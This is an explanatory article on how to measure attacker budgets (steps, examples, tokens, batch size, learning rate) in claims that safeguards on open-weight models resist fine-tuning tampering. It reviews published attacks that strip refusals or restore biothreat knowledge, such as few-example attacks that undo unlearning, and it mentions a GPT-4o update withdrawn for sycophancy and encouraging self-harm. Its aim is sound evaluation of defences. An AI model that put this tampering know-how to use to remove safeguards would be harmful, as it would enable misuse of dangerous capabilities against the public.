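# Units for stating attacker budgets against open-weight model safeguards: steps, tokens, FLOPs, dollars and time

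## What a durability claim says and what an attacker's budget measures

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. Users can then run, study and change the model on their own machines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users can only send requests and receive answers.

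Developers usually build some protection into a model's weights before release. They may train the model to refuse harmful requests, or leave gaps in its knowledge of subjects such as dangerous pathogens. Developers can also filter inputs and outputs on their own servers, but a person who runs the model at home can leave those filters out. A trained-in safeguard is harder to remove because it is stored in the same weights as the model's other capabilities. An attacker can still weaken it by changing the weights or the internal activations they produce while the model runs. Researchers call this tampering.

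When a closed model misbehaves, its developer can withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering the model, but nobody has a reliable way to keep people from using or sharing the copies they already have. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes the same point and adds that halting downloads can slow the spread.

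A safeguard on an open-weight model has to last as long as copies of the model do. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make removing them onerous. Developers and researchers usually express how onerous as a number of training steps. This number is an attacker budget, meaning the resources an attack may use, which could also be counted in tokens, arithmetic operations, money or working time. The difficulty of removing a safeguard ought to bear on whether to release a model at all. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for that decision.

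### Fine-tuning, from tokens to GPU-hours

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of new text. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average roughly three-quarters of a word in English. A training example is one item of training text, such as a question with its answer.

During training, the model predicts each token of an example from the tokens before it, and a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss. The training software then works out, for every weight, which way a small change would lower the loss. It does this for a group of examples, called a batch, and averages the results. A program called the optimiser uses the average to update the weights, and each such update is called a step.

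The effective batch size is the number of examples used in one optimiser step. It counts the examples on all the chips that share the work, including those that a chip with little memory processes in several rounds before the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with an effective batch size of 10 takes 100 steps per epoch, or 300 steps for three epochs. With an effective batch size of 50, three epochs take 60 steps, and the model trains on the same text.

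The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. In its simplest form the update is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) · u(t)

where w(t) stands for the weights before step t, u(t) for the direction that the optimiser has computed from the batch, and η(t) for the learning rate. The learning rate usually changes during a run, and the plan for its rise and fall is the learning-rate schedule. If η is close to zero, thousands of steps leave the model almost as it was. If η is too large, a few steps can ruin it.

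Full-parameter training can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves a good deal of memory by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to some of them. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Only B and A change during training, and together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W.

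A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. These operations make up nearly all the computation in training. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip that does this arithmetic.

An attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model chooses all of these settings, including the number of steps, which is the easiest to read off a training log.

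### The claim in formal terms

In a durability claim, a developer or researcher asserts that a safeguard holds against every attack of a stated kind up to a stated budget. Let θ be the released weights, a(θ) the weights after an attack a, c(a) the cost of that attack, and S a safety score on which higher means safer. The claim is then:

for every attack a in the class A with c(a) ≤ B, S(a(θ)) ≥ τ

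Here B is the budget and τ (tau) is the lowest score that still counts as safe.

For safeguards that rely on a model lacking certain knowledge, researchers often calculate S from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity serve as a proxy for knowledge useful to someone building a weapon. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Because higher accuracy is worse on this test, S is 100 minus the accuracy percentage. A τ of 65 therefore requires accuracy to stay at or below 35%.

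The formula rules out nothing until someone fixes A, c, B and τ. Suppose first that A is open. An attack of 10,000 steps at a learning rate of zero changes no weights, so if A contains only such attacks, every released model satisfies the claim. The choice of A also matters in real cases. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted fine-tuning on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. However, they could use the missing information when the team supplied it in the prompt, and no defence the team tried held against attacks that combined fine-tuning with this kind of retrieval. The durability claim therefore holds for these models if A contains only fine-tuning, but not if A also includes attacks that supply documents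 in the prompt.

The cost measure c determines which attacks fall within the budget. For example, an attack of 200 steps with an effective batch size of 64 uses 12,800 examples, while one of 1,000 steps with an effective batch size of 8 uses 8,000. A limit of 500 steps therefore admits only the first attack, while a limit of 10,000 examples admits only the second. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as measures in use, and treat the use of different measures as one of the unsolved difficulties in evaluating resistance to tampering.

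A durability claim that omits the attacker's budget B is trivial if the budget is taken to be zero, since it then only describes the model on the day of release, and false if the budget is taken to be unlimited, since some attack will succeed. The claim also depends on τ, the highest score the model may have after an attack, and the benchmark doesn't determine what τ should be. For example, a model that scores 35% on WMDP after an attack passes if τ is 40% and fails if it is 30%.

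The class A should also include only attacks that preserve most of the model's capabilities, a condition papers do not always state. Careless fine-tuning can leave a model that complies with every harmful request but can no longer give a useful answer. Without this condition, a safeguard can appear to fail under attacks that leave the model too damaged to be worth misusing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing safeguards against tampering, reports only attacks that lower a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%.

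### TAR and its two budgets

TAR, a training method from August 2024, illustrates these terms because its threat model has a form close to the one above. Its developers considered a compute-bounded adversary, an attacker with full access to the weights but limited computation, and they gave the limit in steps.

To apply TAR, the developers simulate attacks while they train the model. For the version meant to restrict weapons knowledge, they repeatedly ran 64-step fine-tuning attacks on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After each round, they adjusted the weights to make such attacks less effective. They then tested the result against longer and more varied attacks.

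The budget in the TAR paper's claim changed between versions. In the early versions, the developers claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps. They tested up to 5,000 steps with 28 adversaries, each a particular combination of fine-tuning settings. In the later version, they claim resistance only to hundreds of steps. The attacks there run for 500 steps by default, with 26 adversaries for the biology tests and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. Because the largest budget fell by a factor of ten under the same method name, a claim such as "TAR resists fine-tuning" can be checked only if it gives the version of the paper and the number of steps.

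The later version reports these accuracies on WMDP, in per cent:

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

These results are good compared with those of the other defences the developers tested, which averaged between about 61% and 66% in biology after the same attacks. But the last column holds averages, and a durability claim covers every attack in the class. The same 35.2% average could come from twenty attacks that leave accuracy at 27% and six that raise it to 62.5%, and an attacker needs only one of those six. The developers did report that TAR held up less consistently against parameter-efficient methods, such as LoRA, and against some learning rates outside its training range. Hossain and colleagues come closer to the formal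 claim by searching 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model and reporting the most harmful result that keeps the model useful.

TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge. In the biology experiment, accuracy on unrelated subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. This affects how to read the table, because a model that had lost all its knowledge would also score 25% on WMDP.

The developers also tested TAR on refusal, where the missing τ is easier to see. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, against 72.5% for the same Llama model with its ordinary refusal training. TAR was more robust than the baseline, but it is hard to think of a threshold for safe release that a 63.9% success rate would meet. A comparison between two models is not a durability claim about either.

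### Self-reported and outside figures

Published resistance figures tend to shrink when people other than the defence's developers do the testing. According to Casper and colleagues, outside red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a safeguard, shows that state-of-the-art defences last only around several hundred steps. Attackers undo ordinary safety fine-tuning and unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge) within dozens of steps. O'Brien and colleagues also put existing tamper-resistant methods at several hundred steps or fewer, and cite re-tests in which TAR in particular performed poorly. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate is dozens of training examples and a few minutes.

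These statements agree but are not independent. Casper and O'Brien co-wrote both papers, the institute collaborated on *Deep Ignorance*, and the two papers draw on many of the same red-teaming studies. The figure of several hundred steps is best read as the shared judgement of a fairly small group of specialists about one body of work.

Claimed budgets would shrink somewhat even if every developer tested honestly, because adding attacks to A can lower the largest budget at which a claim holds but never raise it. A developer tests the attacks that come to mind, perhaps including those used to train the defence, and an outside team then looks for others. For the same reason, the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* should be counted as a self-reported figure, since the team that built the models tested them up to that budget. The team also ran its attacks on other defences and found its filtered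 models more than ten times as resistant. This comparison is more reliable than the absolute number because the same people attacked both the filtered models and the other defences.

The usual account of the gap also has a problem with its units. Hossain and colleagues, who include Casper, cite the 2025 preprint by Casper and colleagues for the observation that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, compared with several hundred in outside tests. The journal version of March 2026 gives the same numbers but states the developers' figure in examples rather than steps. Whether there is a gap then depends on the batch size. For instance, 10,000 examples take 10,000 steps at an effective batch size of 1, which is many times the outside figure, but 313 steps at an effective batch size of 32, which leaves no gap.

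## Converting fine-tuning steps into examples and tokens

To turn a number of steps into an amount of text, a reader needs two more numbers: how many examples each step uses, and how long the examples are. Then

tokens processed = steps × effective batch size × tokens per example

Multiplying the number of steps by the effective batch size gives the number of examples processed. For instance, an attack of 500 steps with an effective batch size of 32 processes 16,000 examples, or 6.4 million tokens if each example is 400 tokens long.

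Some papers report epochs instead of steps. The number of steps is the dataset size times the number of epochs, divided by the effective batch size. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested the refusal version of TAR with attacks that each ran for ten epochs on 541 chats. That takes about 170 steps with a batch size of 32 and about 340 with a batch size of 16.

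### Batch sizes, padding and loss masks

The batch size given in a paper may not be the effective one. Training software usually asks for the number of examples one chip handles at a time. The effective batch size is that number multiplied by the number of chips and by the number of rounds each chip accumulates before a step. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), a study of how defences hold up as a fine-tuning attack goes on, reports these parts separately. Its runs handled four examples at a time and accumulated two rounds, for an effective batch size of 8, so the 3,375 steps of each run processed 27,000 examples. Using 4 as the effective batch size would give 13,500.

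The same calculation is less certain for the 1,000-step attacks that *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used to re-test TAR. The paper lists a batch size of 32 or 64 in one place, and four GPUs with two rounds of gradient accumulation in another. The attacks with a batch size of 64 processed 64,000 examples each if 64 is the effective batch size, which is the natural reading, or 512,000 if it is the number per GPU in each round.

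The sequence length in a list of settings can also mislead, because it is a maximum. A chip processes the examples in a batch together, so they must be equally long. The software therefore pads shorter examples with filler tokens or packs several short texts into one example to leave few gaps. Multiplying steps by batch size and maximum length gives the number of token slots, which can hold text or filler, so the result is an upper limit on the amount of text.

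In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked unlearned models in runs of up to 3,000 steps, with a batch size of 1 and a maximum length of 1,024 tokens. The longest runs could therefore use at most about 3.1 million tokens. But some runs used abstracts of scientific papers, which are usually a few hundred tokens each, so the model probably trained on less than half that many tokens in those runs.

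If a text is longer than the maximum, the software can either discard the excess or split the text into several examples. With a maximum of 2,048 tokens, a 6,000-token paper becomes one example if the software discards the excess and three if it splits the text.

The model also doesn't learn from every token it processes, because developers who fine-tune on questions and answers often compute the loss on the answers alone. Zloczower and colleagues do this, and count only answer tokens in their attack budgets. Qi and colleagues found that the official code for RepNoise, a defence designed to turn a model's activations on harmful text into noise, computed the loss on the question and the filler as well as the answer.

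Suppose a 100-token question has a 200-token answer and the software pads the pair to 512 tokens. The pair counts as 512 tokens by slots, 300 by text and 200 by answers. The answer count is closest to what the model learns from. It is a poor measure of computation, because the chip processes the question too, and Zloczower and colleagues warn against using it as one. All three counts depend on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, so the same dataset can have different totals for different models.

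### Repeated text and text on other subjects

Tokens processed include repeats, while unique tokens count each text once. In the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, the model had seen all 9,000 training examples by step 1,125. Further training raised the number processed to 27,000, or three passes through the same examples. One of the biology datasets used to attack TAR contained 6,046 examples, according to Qi and colleagues, so an attack of 500 steps with a batch size of 128 passes through it more than ten times.

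Processed tokens largely determine the computing cost, and unique tokens determine how much text the attacker has to find or write. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can run 100 fine-tuning steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost, and that good data may become the main obstacle. If so, unique tokens measure the attacker's burden better, at least when the model really lacks the knowledge.

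A few examples can be enough to restore a capability when the knowledge is still in the weights. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned a model after RMU, a widely studied unlearning method. Three passes over five examples on the restricted subject raised its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, two points short of the original model. At a batch size of 1, that is 15 steps.

Total tokens can also exceed tokens on the restricted subject. For example, an attack of 64 steps with an effective batch size of 16 processes 1,024 examples. If 2% of them are harmful and the rest are ordinary text, the model sees about 20 harmful examples. A budget of 1,024 examples correctly measures the amount of training but overstates the harmful data fiftyfold.

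Which of the two totals is more informative depends on the safeguard. Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned the RMU model on ten examples from a general biology dataset that does not overlap with the restricted one, and accuracy reached 61.6%. Counting only harmful examples would give that attack a budget of zero. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, the models trained on filtered data showed no gain in biothreat knowledge, but those protected by circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations on harmful text, quickly lost their protection. The relevant budget for the filtered models is therefore the amount of text on the restricted subject, while for the models with circuit breaking it may include any text.

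### The *Deep Ignorance* attack

The main attack in *Deep Ignorance* comes with nearly all the figures needed for a conversion. The team fine-tuned its 6.9-billion-parameter models on the WMDP-Bio forget set, a collection of 24,453 documents that the makers of WMDP assembled for research on unlearning. Each run took 10,000 steps with a batch size of 16 and a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, and lasted about 17 hours. It processed 160,000 examples, or 80,000 examples twice. In token slots:

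10,000 × 16 × 2,048 = 327.7 million

The paper reports 305 million tokens, about 7% fewer than 10,000 steps of full examples would contain. Rounding or padding could explain the gap. If every example was full, 305 million tokens would take about 9,300 steps, which may have been rounded up to 10,000. If there were exactly 10,000 steps, the average example would contain 1,906 tokens of text and 142 of padding.

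The documents fit a mixture of the two. Over two passes, 305 million tokens means about 152 million unique tokens, or some 6,200 per document. This is three times the maximum length, so the team must have split the documents. Truncating each one at 2,048 tokens would have left at most about 100 million tokens over two passes. If the software split every document separately, and the last piece was half full on average, two passes would take about 10,800 steps. The reported 10,000 is between that and the 9,300 for full packing. A 7% gap hardly matters for comparing papers, but 305 million is the better figure to quote because the team counted it.

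Tamirisa and colleagues split the same collection into 598,933 examples of up to 256 tokens. That makes about 153 million token slots, almost exactly half of 305 million. The agreement is partly luck, since the two teams' models use different tokenisers, but it suggests that both teams processed more or less the whole collection. Example counts are hard to compare without example lengths, since the same documents make 80,000 examples in one paper and about 600,000 in the other.

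Steps also differ in size within *Deep Ignorance*. Each pretraining step processed about 4.2 million tokens, the same number as 128 steps of the attack.

The team ran the attack four times on each model, twice with full-parameter training and twice with LoRA. It compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one and with unfiltered models that had undergone circuit breaking. Models can often answer WMDP questions from the wording of the options alone, so the team kept only the 868 biology questions for which this did not work. It also used a second test that does not present the options side by side. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning attack better than all the others on both tests. They did not come first against one other attack, which altered the models' internal activations, but this result appeared only on the multiple-choice test.

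The result is limited evidence for two reasons. The published curves show the mean of the four runs, but a durability claim must hold for the strongest run. The range of scores is also narrow. Before any attack, the unfiltered model answered 43.2% of the 868 questions correctly and the filtered models about 34% to 35%, so an attack that restored everything the filtering had removed would raise accuracy by only about nine points.

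The safeguard still held when testing stopped at 10,000 steps. This makes 10,000 steps a tested-up-to figure rather than a break point, which is a budget at which testers saw a safeguard fail.

### Ranking attacks by examples instead of steps

O'Brien et al. compared their attack with those in ten earlier papers that used fine-tuning to bring out dual-use biological knowledge. The ten papers are by Łucki et al., Qi et al., Tamirisa et al., Hu et al. (2024), Sheshadri et al. (2024), Deeb and Roger (2024), Che et al. (2025), Fan et al. (2025), Muhamed et al. (2025) and Qian et al. (2025). For each paper, O'Brien et al. listed the largest number of unique examples, batch size and number of steps. The table below also includes steps multiplied by batch size and sorts the papers by that product.

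| Paper | Max. steps | Max. batch size | Steps × batch size | Max. unique examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 | 50,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 | 54,258 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 398 | 32 | 12,736 | 1,273 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 6,280 | 628 |
| Qian and colleagues | 1,470 | 4 | 5,880 | 735 |
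| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Fan and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 60 | 20 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 32 | 15 |

The attack by Łucki and colleagues ranks second in steps but only seventh in examples, because each of its steps uses a single example. The attacks on TAR by its own developers rank sixth in steps but tie for second in examples. *Deep Ignorance* ranks first in both, with 20 times as many steps as the TAR developers' attacks but only 2.5 times as many examples.

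The three maxima in a row may come from different experiments. For example, a paper's longest attack may have used a small batch, so the products are upper bounds. The number of unique examples provides a rough check, because an attack that makes a whole number of passes through its dataset processes a multiple of that number, apart from a partly filled last batch. Eight of the ten earlier papers fit this pattern (5,880 is eight times 735, and 6,280 is ten times 628), so the maxima in those rows could well describe a single run.

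The rows for Qi and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues are the exceptions. Both teams ran attacks with the listed steps and batch size, so the product of 64,000 is correct if the listed batch sizes are effective batch sizes. However, the figures for unique examples are misleading. TAR's developers used the dataset of 54,258 examples in the simulated attacks during training, not in the later tests. The attacks with a batch size of 128 repeated a much smaller dataset. The 50,000 for Qi and colleagues appears to combine two datasets that they used in separate attacks, the larger of which has 42,426 examples.

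The table also doesn't rank safeguards by strength, because it gives the length of whole runs, and O'Brien and colleagues note that some runs went on much longer than the attack needed. For example, Łucki and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps, although 15 were nearly enough against RMU. In the *Deep Ignorance* row, the same column instead shows how much training a safeguard withstood.

Counting examples is only a partial improvement on counting steps because examples vary in length. The next table adds the maximum example length for three of these papers and for the more recent attack by Zloczower and colleagues.

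| Attack | Steps | Examples processed | Max. length | Token slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,024 | 3.1 million |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 27,000 | 512 | 13.8 million |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, largest batch | 500 | 64,000 | 256 | 16.4 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 160,000 | 2,048 | 327.7 million |

The entry for Tamirisa and colleagues assumes that the 256-token limit they give for two of their biology datasets also applied to the dataset in these attacks. If it did, the lead of *Deep Ignorance* over TAR's own tests is 20-fold in tokens, the same as in steps. Its batches contain an eighth as many examples, but each example can be eight times as long, so the two differences happen to cancel.

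*Deep Ignorance* used about 3 times as many steps as the longest run by Łucki and colleagues, but about 53 times as many examples and 107 times as many token slots. Of these units, tokens best measure the amount of training text, although two attacks with equal token counts can have different effects.

### Comparing steps within one experiment

Step counts remain a sound basis for comparison when the same attack runs on several models. Batch size and sequence length are then the same on both sides and cancel out:

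(s₁ × b × L) / (s₂ × b × L) = s₁ / s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the numbers of steps that two models withstand, b is the effective batch size and L is the length of the examples. This is why the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues report over circuit breaking would be the same in examples or tokens.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to each of four models, then trained the defended and undefended versions on the same harmful examples for the same number of steps. They scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for a harmful request. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the highest of three learning rates, the six defended versions ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528. The defences therefore made almost no difference by the end of the run, and this holds whatever unit is used to measure the training, because all seven versions had processed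 the same examples.

The cancellation is less exact between different base models. The same 3,375 steps contain different numbers of answer tokens for Llama and Qwen, because their tokenisers divide the text differently. The cancellation fails altogether when a paper varies the batch size between attacks. The TAR paper uses 500-step attacks with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128, so 500 steps can mean 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 examples.

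## Checking how far batch size, learning rate and schedule change the result

The number of tokens in an attack measures how much text the model processed, but not how much the training changed the model. Two attacks that train on the same text can end differently if one uses larger batches or a higher learning rate. Anyone comparing durability claims needs a rough estimate of the size of these effects.

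### The trade-off between steps and examples

A larger batch gives the optimiser a more accurate direction, so each step makes more progress. The benefit shrinks as batches grow, because a direction that is already accurate has little room to improve. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives a formula for this effect.

Let G be the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss averaged over all the training data. A batch of b examples yields a noisy estimate of G, and the variance of the noise is proportional to 1/b. After a step of size η along this estimate, the expected change in the loss is approximately

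−η|G|² + ½η²(c + d/b)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, where c depends on how sharply the loss curves along G, and d on how much the examples disagree. The best step size is η = |G|²/(c + d/b), and the loss then falls by

ΔL(b) = ΔLmax / (1 + n/b), where n = d/c

ΔLmax is the fall that a noise-free gradient would give, and n is called the gradient noise scale. A run that would take Smin steps with noise-free gradients therefore takes

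S = Smin(1 + n/b) steps and E = b × S = Smin(n + b) examples

With very large batches, S approaches its minimum, Smin. With very small ones, E approaches its own minimum, Emin = n × Smin. It follows that S/Smin − 1 = n/b and E/Emin − 1 = b/n, and multiplying the two gives

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps (Emin/Smin). A run at that size takes twice both minimums. Larger batches save few further steps and need more data.

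Suppose that breaking a certain safeguard takes at least 100 steps and at least 3,200 examples. The critical batch size is then 32, and the formula gives these break points:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 |
| 32 | 200 | 6,400 |
| 128 | 125 | 16,000 |
| 320 | 110 | 35,200 |

A developer who tests with batches of 8 could truthfully report that this safeguard held for 400 steps, although an attack with batches of 32 would break it in 200.

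The table also shows when each unit is reliable. Well below the critical batch size, the number of examples is nearly fixed. Going from batches of 1 to batches of 8 cuts the steps by 85% but adds only 21% to the examples. Well above the critical size, the number of steps is nearly fixed. Going from batches of 128 to 320 cuts the steps by 12% and more than doubles the examples.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers, game-playing agents and a small language model, and it fitted most of their results well. They chose the best learning rate separately for each batch size, as the derivation requires. If a tester changes the batch size without retuning the learning rate, the results may not follow the formula.

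The critical batch size also varies for a single model. In the language model it was about 700 tokens early in training and averaged 100,000 over the whole run. It depends on the target performance, so an attack that restores nearly all of the knowledge could have a larger critical batch size than one that restores a little, even against the same safeguard. The noise scale depends on the learning rate too. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size 16-fold for part of a run, the noise scale rose 16-fold, and it fell back when they restored the old settings.

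### Measurements of the critical batch size since 2024

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of the update for each weight. Merrill, Arora and colleagues therefore measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They used snapshots of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from various points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that left the loss almost unchanged.

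The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of pretraining, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. The pattern was similar in both models. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, so it is a poor substitute for direct measurement. Merrill and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with batches that grew during the run, and it reached a slightly lower loss than the original in 43% fewer steps.

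*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) calculates the critical batch size from the length of the run, using a formula that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. The formula gives a critical batch size of about 22.9 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens, so ten times as much training raises it about threefold.

These results don't make clear whether published attacks fall above or below the critical batch size. TAR's developers used up to 128 examples of 256 tokens per step, or 32,768 token slots. That is about 1/500 of the OLMo plateau, so if the plateau applied to fine-tuning, examples or tokens would be much better units than steps. But extending the formula down to that attack's total of 16.4 million token slots gives a critical size of only about 56,000 tokens. The attack would then be close to the turning point, where neither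 steps nor examples are stable.

Both estimates come from pretraining, and fine-tuning may differ. McCandlish and colleagues expect larger critical batch sizes on tasks whose examples have less in common, which suggests a smaller critical batch size for a dataset on a single subject.

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), Marek, Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on mathematics problems for five epochs, with batch sizes of 16 and 1. Both runs processed the same examples, but the run with batch size 1 took 16 times as many steps. They conclude from this and their pretraining experiments that very small batches match or beat large ones if the other settings are right.

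Durability claims rarely state β2, a setting in the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, and β2 controls how quickly old gradients fade from that average. With β2 at 0.95, a gradient's influence halves in about 13.5 steps, which is about 216 examples with batches of 16 but only about 14 with batches of 1. Marek and colleagues raised β2 to 0.997 for the smaller batch, which restored the half-life to about 230 examples. They also repeated an earlier experiment in which small batches had done worse, and the disadvantage disappeared once they adjusted β2. A paper that varies the batch size of its attacks without adjusting β2 therefore also changes how many examples it takes for a gradient's influence to halve.

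There is no settled rule for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size either. McCandlish and colleagues found that the best rate for Adam rises in proportion to the batch size raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, then levels off. Merrill and colleagues scale the rate with the square root of the batch size, which would raise it 32-fold between batches of 1 and 1,024. Marek and colleagues found that raising it about threefold worked better in a small model. A tester who wants to know how batch size affects a safeguard has to search for a good rate at each size.

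### Batch size in tests of safeguards

Nobody appears to have tested McCandlish's relation on safeguard removal. A proper test would fix a level of damage and find the fewest steps that cause it at each batch size, retuning the learning rate each time. The closest published experiment is in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which reports how harmless training data can weaken refusals. The experiment trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a GPT-4 judge rated highly harmful, which was 0.3% before training.

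| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4 | 37.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 |

All eight runs processed the same examples, so the runs with batches of 128 took an eighth as many steps as those with batches of 16. Their harmful share was only about a quarter to a third lower, a much smaller difference than you would expect from the step counts alone.

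The results don't fit the formula well. With a fixed number of examples, the formula predicts that each doubling of the batch size reduces progress by more than the last. In the experiment, the harmful share stopped falling at a batch size of 64 and rose slightly at 128. This is weak evidence against the formula, because the experiment did not retune the learning rate for each batch size or measure the time to reach a fixed target. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also found no steady trend. With 100 selected training examples, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20.

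More training does not always do more damage, either. In further runs on Alpaca, the share of harmful responses fell between one epoch and five, from 31.8% to 23.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 16.1% to 13.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. McCandlish's formula describes steady progress on the training objective, and training on harmless instructions does not target refusals. The formula is more likely to hold when the attacker trains directly on the restricted material.

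Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, give a reason to worry less about batch size. Their framework scores a model throughout an attack of 500 steps, instead of only at the end. At step t the score is

safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Both are measured every 100 steps, and the score is their product integrated over the run. The published scores are below 1, so they are in effect averages over the 500 steps. A model scores high only if it keeps getting the WMDP questions wrong while staying accurate on the general tests.

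Dahlgren and Muhamed ran their standard attacks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a batch size of 8 and again with a batch size of 4. The score moved from 0.314 to 0.292, a difference of 0.022. They call this stable because scores across their eleven models range from 0.145 to 0.358. The change is about a tenth of that range.

However, a difference of 0.022 is larger than seven of the ten gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B is fifth with 0.316, and a score of 0.292 would put it just below a Llama 3 model protected by representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking, which scored 0.297. The choice of batch size could therefore change whether that defence appears to help. The real effect on the ranking is unknown, because the other ten models' scores might also have changed with batches of 4.

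The test also has two weaknesses. First, both runs took 500 steps, so the one with batches of 4 processed half as many examples, and the comparison mixes the effect of batch size with that of the amount of training. Second, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no special defence of its biology knowledge, so an attack has little to restore and changing the batch size is unlikely to make much difference. The same test on a defended model would give more evidence about durability.

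### Adding up the learning rates

In the Alpaca experiment, raising the learning rate 2.5-fold roughly doubled the harmful share at every batch size, with no change in steps or examples. A budget stated without the learning rate does not reflect this difference.

A simple sum captures part of it. Adam updates each weight by

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) · m(t) / (√v(t) + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient for that weight, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value. The fraction is then 1 or −1, and the weight moves by exactly η(t), however large or small the gradient is. When the gradient varies, the fraction is usually smaller. The total distance a weight can travel is therefore limited, roughly, by the sum of the learning rates:

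|w(T) − w(0)| ≲ η(0) + η(1) + … + η(T−1)

A run of 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a run of 10,000 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁶ have the same learning rate summed over all steps, 0.02. A safeguard that survives the longer run has not necessarily withstood more change to the model's weights. In plain gradient descent, the change also depends on the size of the gradients, so the sum alone does not limit how far the weights can move.

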